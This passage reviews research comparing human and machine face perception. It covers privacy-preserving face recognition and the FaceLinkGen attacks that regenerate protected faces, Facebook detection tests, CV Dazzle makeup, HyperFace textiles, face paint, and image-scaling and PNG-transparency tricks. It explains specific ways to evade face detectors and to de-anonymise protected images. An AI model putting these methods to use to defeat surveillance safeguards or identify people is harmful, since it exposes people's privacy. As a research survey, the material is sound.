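Some models changed their answers considerably when the researchers reworded the question, for example by asking about a "structure" instead of a "pattern". The threshold also depends on both what a model detects and how readily it answers yes. Its formula assumes that a model never reports a pattern in a blank picture. This is doubtful, because one model in Chen and colleagues' tests of illusory faces classified every plain patch of color as human.

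Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, tested 45 models without asking them questions. They gave each model pairs of pictures, such as a faint striped patch and a plain gray field, and measured how differently the part of the model that processes pictures responded to the two. None of the models followed the human curve for detecting faint patterns, but some versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP matched human results on masking well.

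The masking result is more relevant to a cover texture. It suggests that a pattern that makes a face harder for people to see may also weaken the response of some networks, which would make it harder to hide a face from people but not from networks. But the comparison depends on viewing distance, which a network doesn't have, so Cai and colleagues assumed 60 pixels per degree of the visual field. They acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary and that another value would shift a model's results towards coarser or finer detail.

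### From objects to faces

The results for objects do not show how a face detector would respond to a hybrid. Gavrikov and colleagues' models chose between names of objects, while a detector determines whether a picture contains a face and is trained on different pictures. A direct test would combine a coarse face with a fine picture that contains no face, or a fine face with a coarse picture that contains no face, and check whether people and detectors find the face. The cutoff between coarse and fine would have to be set in cycles per face, because detectors search for faces of many sizes.

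If a face fills a hybrid with a cutoff of 34 cycles per image, and the program averages pixels when it shrinks the image, everything that reaches a Viola-Jones detector's 12-cycle window comes from the coarse picture. The detector should therefore report a coarse face that a person standing close might overlook. If the face takes up a third of the picture's width, the cutoff is about 11 cycles per face, and the coarse picture still supplies nearly everything.

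The prediction for RetinaFace is less clear. Its smallest anchor boxes are 16 pixels wide, and a face of that size holds at most 8 cycles, so the network must have learned to find small faces without fine detail. It could use coarse detail, fine detail or both on a large face, and its design does not show which.

### Identifying a face that people cannot see

Some identification systems deliberately exploit the difference between people and networks. A bank, for example, might want to check a customer's face without receiving a picture that its staff could recognize. The customer's phone converts the photograph into a protected form in which people see almost nothing, and a network on the bank's server identifies the customer from that. This task is identification rather than detection, since another program has already found the face.

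*DuetFace* (2022) reports that networks can identify people with acceptable accuracy using only fine content that people can hardly see. *PartialFace*, a later system by Mi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Random Frequency Components*, protects a picture in three steps:

1. Enlarge the picture eightfold, divide it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and rewrite each block as 64 numbers, from its average brightness to its finest variation. The numbers of one kind from all the blocks form a channel.
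2. Remove the 10 channels with the largest average values, which hold at least 95% of the total.
3. Pick a small random set of the remaining 54 channels and shuffle their order.

The second step is enough to hide the face from people, and a network trained on the 54 remaining channels is almost as accurate as one trained on all 64. But this step does not stop another network from restoring the face. The 54 channels together hold 54 numbers for each pixel of the original picture, which had only one per color. When Mi and colleagues kept only a small fixed set of channels, the restored faces were very blurred, but identification accuracy fell by as much as 9%. With random sets, the network learned from different channels in different pictures, and Mi and colleagues report that it remained accurate.

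"Coarse" has an unusual meaning here, because the channel of average brightness is practically the original photograph. After the enlargement, each block covers only one pixel of that photograph. *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition with Learnable Privacy Budgets in Frequency Domain* (2022) finds that this channel is crucial for what people see but has little effect on identification. The other channels record how brightness changes around each pixel. These changes can still trace the outlines of a face, so people may miss the face mainly because the remaining contrast is low. Raising the contrast might make some outlines visible again.

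Later systems use methods other than selecting channels by how visible they are. *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Trainable Feature Subtraction* (2024) presents *MinusFace*, which uses a network to redraw the face, subtracts the result from the original, and scrambles what is left. *DecoyFace* (2026) takes the content an attacker would need to restore the face and replaces it with content from another person, so a network trained to undo the protection produces the wrong face.

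All these systems use networks trained on the protected pictures, so their accuracy does not imply that an identification system trained on normal photographs would recognize anyone in the protected ones.

### Attacks that make the face visible again

In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) attacked PartialFace, MinusFace and DecoyFace without trying to recover the original photograph. They started with two copies of a network that turns a face into a list of numbers describing whose face it is. One copy received ordinary photographs, and the other learned to produce the same list from the protected versions. An image generator then drew a new face from the list. The attacker must be able to run the protection on other photographs, but does not need to know how it works.

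Across the three systems, a commercial face-matching service from Face++ accepted 81.0% to 99.4% of the new faces as the original person, and one from Amazon accepted 74.9% to 99.6%. Guo and colleagues rebuilt DecoyFace because its code was not public, and their version performed much like the published one. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another attack that reconstructs faces from protected pictures.

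Guo and colleagues used the two services in place of human judges. This is a weakness because the systems are supposed to hide a face from people, and software can accept a match that a person would reject. The new faces look like ordinary portraits, so people would certainly see a face, but the services' acceptance rates do not show how often people would recognize the right person.

Guo and colleagues also attacked tools with the opposite aim, which alter a photograph so that friends still recognize the person but software does not. They trained a network to match altered photographs to unaltered ones of the same person. Training on 2,048 photographs of 1,024 people was enough for its first choice to be correct in 48.4% to 89.6% of searches, depending on the tool. They argue that people and networks use largely the same information about a face, so if one can still recognize it, the other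 can learn to. If so, people and a particular program can respond differently to a picture, but a new program trained on such pictures may respond as people do.

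## Observations of deployed face detection

Researchers could themselves run most of the detectors and networks described so far. Wilber and colleagues instead tested face detection in daily use on Facebook, uploading more than 19,000 altered photographs through test accounts. Their results, published in 2016, describe an old version of the software, but they show a single system both missing faces that people could see and detecting faces where people saw none.

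### Altered photographs on Facebook

When Wilber and colleagues darkened photographs until people could hardly find the faces, Facebook still detected 94% of them. Strong random noise, which left the faces easy for people to find, cut detection to 22%. Spots covering about 40% of a face also hid it from the software, although people could still see where the face was.

The same detector can find faces that people miss and miss faces that people see, because darkening and noise damage an image differently. Darkening keeps the pattern of a face but shrinks its contrast. Suppose a filter cuts every pixel to a twentieth of its value, so that an eye of brightness 60 drops to 3 and a cheek of brightness 200 drops to 10. On an ordinary screen, both now give off less than 1% of the light of a white pixel, and a person in a lit room sees black. The software reads the values 3 and 10 from the file,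 where the cheek is still more than three times as bright as the eye. A program can scale these values back up, or learn from dark training photographs to respond to small differences. Facebook did not say which method, if any, its detector used.

Noise roughly preserves each region's average brightness but adds false detail at every pixel. Facebook's detector may have been sensitive to noise at scales that people don't use, as Subramanian and colleagues' object classifiers were. The spots completely remove parts of the face. A person can work out from the hair, neck and body that a face is there, but the detector perhaps could not.

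A viewer could make the darkened faces visible again in seconds by turning up the picture's brightness. Whether a person sees them therefore depends partly on the screen and the room. No equally simple adjustment would have let Facebook's detector find the faces with spots.

The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about the software. Wilber and colleagues seem to have divided the filters into "human-hurting" and "machine-hurting" by how the pictures looked to them, rather than by counting the faces that other viewers found. This is probably good enough for a nearly black photograph, but it doesn't show how many faces people missed, or how strong each filter would have to be for people and the software to do equally well.

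A detection rate of 22% also gives little privacy to someone who posts often. If each photograph had an independent 22% chance of detection, Facebook would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.78¹⁰) of finding the face in at least one of ten photographs.

### Faces among textures

*Perceptual Annotation* (Scheirer, Anthony and colleagues, 2014) measured how well people could find faces that were mostly covered. In its online test, "Face in the Branches", people saw three pictures side by side for 450 or 900 milliseconds and pressed a key to say which one contained a face. The face was 50 to 250 pixels tall and could be anywhere in a picture of 300 by 300 pixels. All 50 faces used were ones that Google's photo program Picasa could detect when uncovered, so Picasa's later misses were not due to unusually difficult faces.

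Four versions of the test used background noise with the same contrast at each scale as the faces. The fifth used a texture that also copied some finer statistics of the face pictures but scrambled the arrangement of their parts. With the noise backgrounds, people were nearly perfect when 40% of the face was visible. They did significantly worse with the face-like texture, which supports the idea that a cover hides a face better when its detail resembles the face's.

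Even so, people did better than the detectors on both backgrounds. Picasa and a detector from Face.com, a company that Facebook had bought, found practically no faces at levels of visibility where people were almost always right. In Wilber and colleagues' summary of this test, people needed 25% of the face to be visible for 60% accuracy, while Picasa needed about 60%. The Picasa figure roughly agrees with the result for spots on Facebook, since a face that is 40% covered is 60% visible.

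The accuracy figures need some care. Someone who guesses among three pictures is right a third of the time, so Scheirer and colleagues rescaled the human scores to start at zero:

adjusted accuracy = (raw accuracy − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3).

If the 60% in the summary comes from the adjusted curve, people actually chose the right picture about 73% of the time. The exact positions on the curve are also uncertain, because the paper gives the visible portion of the image as 10% to 30% but reports results at 40%.

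The task favored people as well. They knew that one of the three pictures contained a face, so a faint hunch was enough to choose. Picasa had to classify each picture separately, and its makers would have set a threshold that suppressed weak detections to avoid false ones. A fairer comparison would treat the picture with the highest detector score as the detector's choice, but Picasa's scores were not available. The gap between people and Picasa was large enough that the task probably doesn't explain all of it.

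Picasa also missed many faces that nobody had covered. In a collection of 25,993 faces from Flickr photographs, it failed to detect 10,496, or 40%. Scheirer and colleagues showed people 4,461 of these missed faces, mixed with pieces of background, for 50 milliseconds each. They then used the answers to train a better detector.

The training method starts from a standard penalty, max(0, 1 − z), where z is positive if the program gives the right answer and grows with its confidence. Whenever z is below 1, the method adds a second penalty, c, based on people's results on the same picture, such as the share who answered correctly. If z is 0.2, the standard penalty is 0.8. The total is 1.75 for a picture that 95% of people got right, but only 1.2 for one that 40% got right. This pushes the program hardest to correct its errors on pictures that people find easy.

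This raised accuracy in every comparison. Scheirer and colleagues also used the method to filter the candidates from a deliberately permissive Viola-Jones detector, and the combination beat the best published results of the time on a standard set of 2,845 photographs. Measuring where people and a detector disagree can help bring the detector closer to human judgement.

### Makeup and textiles made for cameras

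Harvey's *CV Dazzle* describes a method, begun in 2010, that uses makeup and hair rather than image editing to hide a face from a Viola-Jones detector while leaving it plainly visible to people. An evolutionary search first produced the pictures that OpenCV's face cascades responded to most strongly. These had dark eyes, a clear nose bridge, a shadow under the nose and matching left and right halves. The makeup reverses that pattern with light patches on dark areas and dark patches on light ones, and hair covers part of the nose bridge or one eye.

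Harvey tested five of these looks against four OpenCV cascades. The cascades missed the face in 19 of the 20 combinations, and only the cascade for profile faces detected the first look. Harvey published the settings, so anyone can repeat the test. But the test used posed photographs with passport-style lighting, and Harvey warns that overhead light would move the shadows and change the result. DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines* reports that the looks it shows also passed a test against Facebook, but gives no detection rates.

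Since 2016, Harvey has advised against using these five looks because neural networks have replaced the detector they were designed for. Noever and McKee (2024), in *Novel AI Camera Camouflage*, report that BetaFace, a commercial face-analysis service, detected the face in an example of CV Dazzle and in several other well-known disguises. They tested too few pictures to give a detection rate. Two looks from 2020 target neural networks that identify people, but Harvey gives no measurements for them.

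Harvey designed HyperFace, the textile pattern of false faces, to exploit programs that keep only the largest or most confident detection in a picture. A program that keeps every detection would still report the wearer's face, along with the false ones. Harvey's evidence is a set of example pictures that show many detections on the pattern and a weaker response to the real face. It doesn't include a success rate for a moving wearer. Harvey now says that HyperFace is no longer useful as camouflage.

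Ordinary face paint gives a better idea of how newer detectors perform. Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*, collected 500 pairs of photographs from the web, each pair showing one person with and without a facial tattoo or face paint. They ran three detectors on the photographs, each of which contained a single visible face. The table shows how often each detector found no face.

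| Share of the face covered | dlib (free software) | MTCNN | Commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Less than a third | 1.3% | 0% | 0.6% |
| One to two thirds | 6.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| More than two thirds | 13.6% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

Heavy paint caused many more misses, often when it covered the area around the eyes, but all three detectors still made at least one detection in at least 79% of the most heavily painted pictures. The bottom row covers 147 pictures, so its rates are based on 20 or 30 failures per detector. The true number of missed faces is higher, because Ibsen and colleagues counted only pictures with no detection, and in some others the detector marked something other than the face. Probably few of these people were trying to fool software. A design aimed at a particular detector could evade it more often, as the optimized patches of Ma et al.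 are meant to.

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) asked product designers to invent disguises without telling them how face recognition software works. They tried 50 ideas in the laboratory, and 19 fooled every system they used, but most of the makeup failed. They then ran the most realistic recent test, filming 39 people who walked up to a camera at an imitation entrance gate wearing goggles, hats or glasses with lights, or thin printed tubes of fabric pulled over the face.

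Petrelli and colleagues ran the same videos through software available in late 2022 and again through newer models in January 2024. Of the 22 white participants behind fabric printed with lines, the best system in the first round identified 18% and the best in the second identified 76%. Because the videos were the same, this improvement came from the software. Both figures are optimistic because each comes from the system that did best on that disguise. However, the best result for the eight black participants in goggles fell from 43% to 38%.

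These identification rates do not show directly whether the software detected a face, so the number of detections is more useful here. With MTCNN, the second round produced 394 detections in the videos of white participants without a disguise and 361 when they wore the lined fabric. The videos varied in length and some detections may have been false, but MTCNN evidently found most of the covered faces.

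*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes face paint in simple stripes and chevrons, optimized to prevent identification. In one simulation, a pattern designed against one network cut that network's accuracy to 3.7%, but another network with a different design still identified 70.8% of the faces. The detector RetinaFace had found and cropped each face before the program added the paint, so the simulation could not show whether the paint would also hide the face from a detector.

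### When people and software receive different pixels

All these disguises present the same scene to people and to the camera. With a digital file, though, software often changes the picture before detection, so the person and the detector may be given different pictures. A difference between their results is then not a perceptual gap, because the results might match if both were given the same pixels.

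Resizing can cause a mismatch between what a person sees and what a detector receives. Suppose a program shrinks a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 128 by 128 by copying one pixel from each 8-by-8 block and ignoring the other 63. A person looking at the full picture sees mainly the ignored pixels, and the copied ones look like faint noise at most. The copied pixels can therefore form a completely different picture in the smaller image.

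Researchers have known of this problem since at least *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017). *Decamouflage* (2020) illustrates it with a picture that people see as a sheep but turns into a wolf when the software shrinks it. The network receives the shrunken picture and correctly labels it "wolf", as a person would. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that some common vision systems were vulnerable at their default settings.

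*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces the problem to scaling methods that do not treat all pixels equally. It recommends area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block. In the example above, the one pixel that used to determine the result would contribute only 1/64 of it. The small picture would look much like the large one seen from a distance.

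This kind of mismatch may have helped McCoyd and Wagner's first spoof images. It is less likely to explain why the white picture passed their screen-and-camera test, because the camera's blur mixes neighboring pixels before the software receives them.

Transparency can cause a mismatch without any resizing. Some file formats, such as PNG, store a color for every pixel and also an opacity α, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). An image viewer combines the stored color with the background behind the picture:

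shown = α × stored + (1 − α) × background.

For example, a pixel with a stored brightness of 40 and an opacity of 0.25 appears on a white page as 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 255, or about 201. A person sees light gray, but a program that ignores the opacity reads 40, which is nearly black. Across a whole picture, the stored colors can form a different image from the one a person sees.

Noever and McKee made an image file that people saw as an ordinary face, but whose stored colors showed a face with dark paint across the brow and jaw. Microsoft's Bing Visual Search found similar faces for the normal picture but no matches for the altered file. They conclude that the service read only the stored colors and failed to find a face there. The lack of matches is weak evidence that detection failed, because a search can also return no matches after detecting a face.

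The example combines a difference in input with a possible difference in perception. The software received different pixels from those the person saw, but those pixels also showed a face, which a person looking at them would probably have noticed. If the software did miss the painted face, that was a true difference in perception, and the transparency only hid the paint from the person.

Software can avoid the mismatch by combining the colors with the background, as an image viewer does, before it looks for a face. The same file can look different on a white page and a black one, so a thorough program would check both backgrounds.

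### Testing a product from outside

Researchers who run their own detector can look at the picture after the program has resized it and check whether a person would still see a face. Wilber and colleagues could not do this with Facebook, so they could not tell whether processing before detection had caused a miss. The site might also have detected a face without drawing a box, perhaps because the detection was small or weak. This difference doesn't matter to a user who only wants to avoid tags, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the software can find the face, because the company could still use a detection that the site doesn't display.

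Changes over time also make deployed detectors hard to study. Facebook's 2016 detector is no longer available for comparison, so new uploads could show that the results had changed but not which part of the system caused the change. Repeating the same uploads every few months, together with unaltered photographs, would at least show when a change happened. Petrelli and colleagues could separate the effect of newer software from the effect of the disguises because they had kept their videos and used software that anyone can download.

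The researchers had planned to use real surveillance cameras, but the equipment they could get was part of a closed system that did not send video to other software. They also avoided commercial services to keep participants' faces on their own computers. The study therefore does not test a product in use, although its people and movement are realistic.

Personal experience is even weaker evidence. The magazine Dazed, which noted renewed interest in such makeup in 2025, quotes someone who wore it at a protest, was photographed by the police and never heard from them again. The police may have failed to identify the wearer, but they may also never have searched for a match or had no reason to follow one up.

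Tests with volunteers provide better evidence on current systems, though they address a different question. The 2025 study sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security measured detection directly and found that some systems detected far fewer darker-skinned than lighter-skinned people, which shows that large failures can still occur without any disguise. In a 2022 British police trial cited by Petrelli and colleagues, the software correctly identified 89% of volunteers on London streets. That figure does not separate failures to detect a face from failures to match one.

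No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Wilber and colleagues' uploads on a current social network, or to have shown the same altered photographs to a representative group of people. It is therefore unknown whether today's products still detect faces that people miss in dark photographs and still fail to detect faces in noisy ones.
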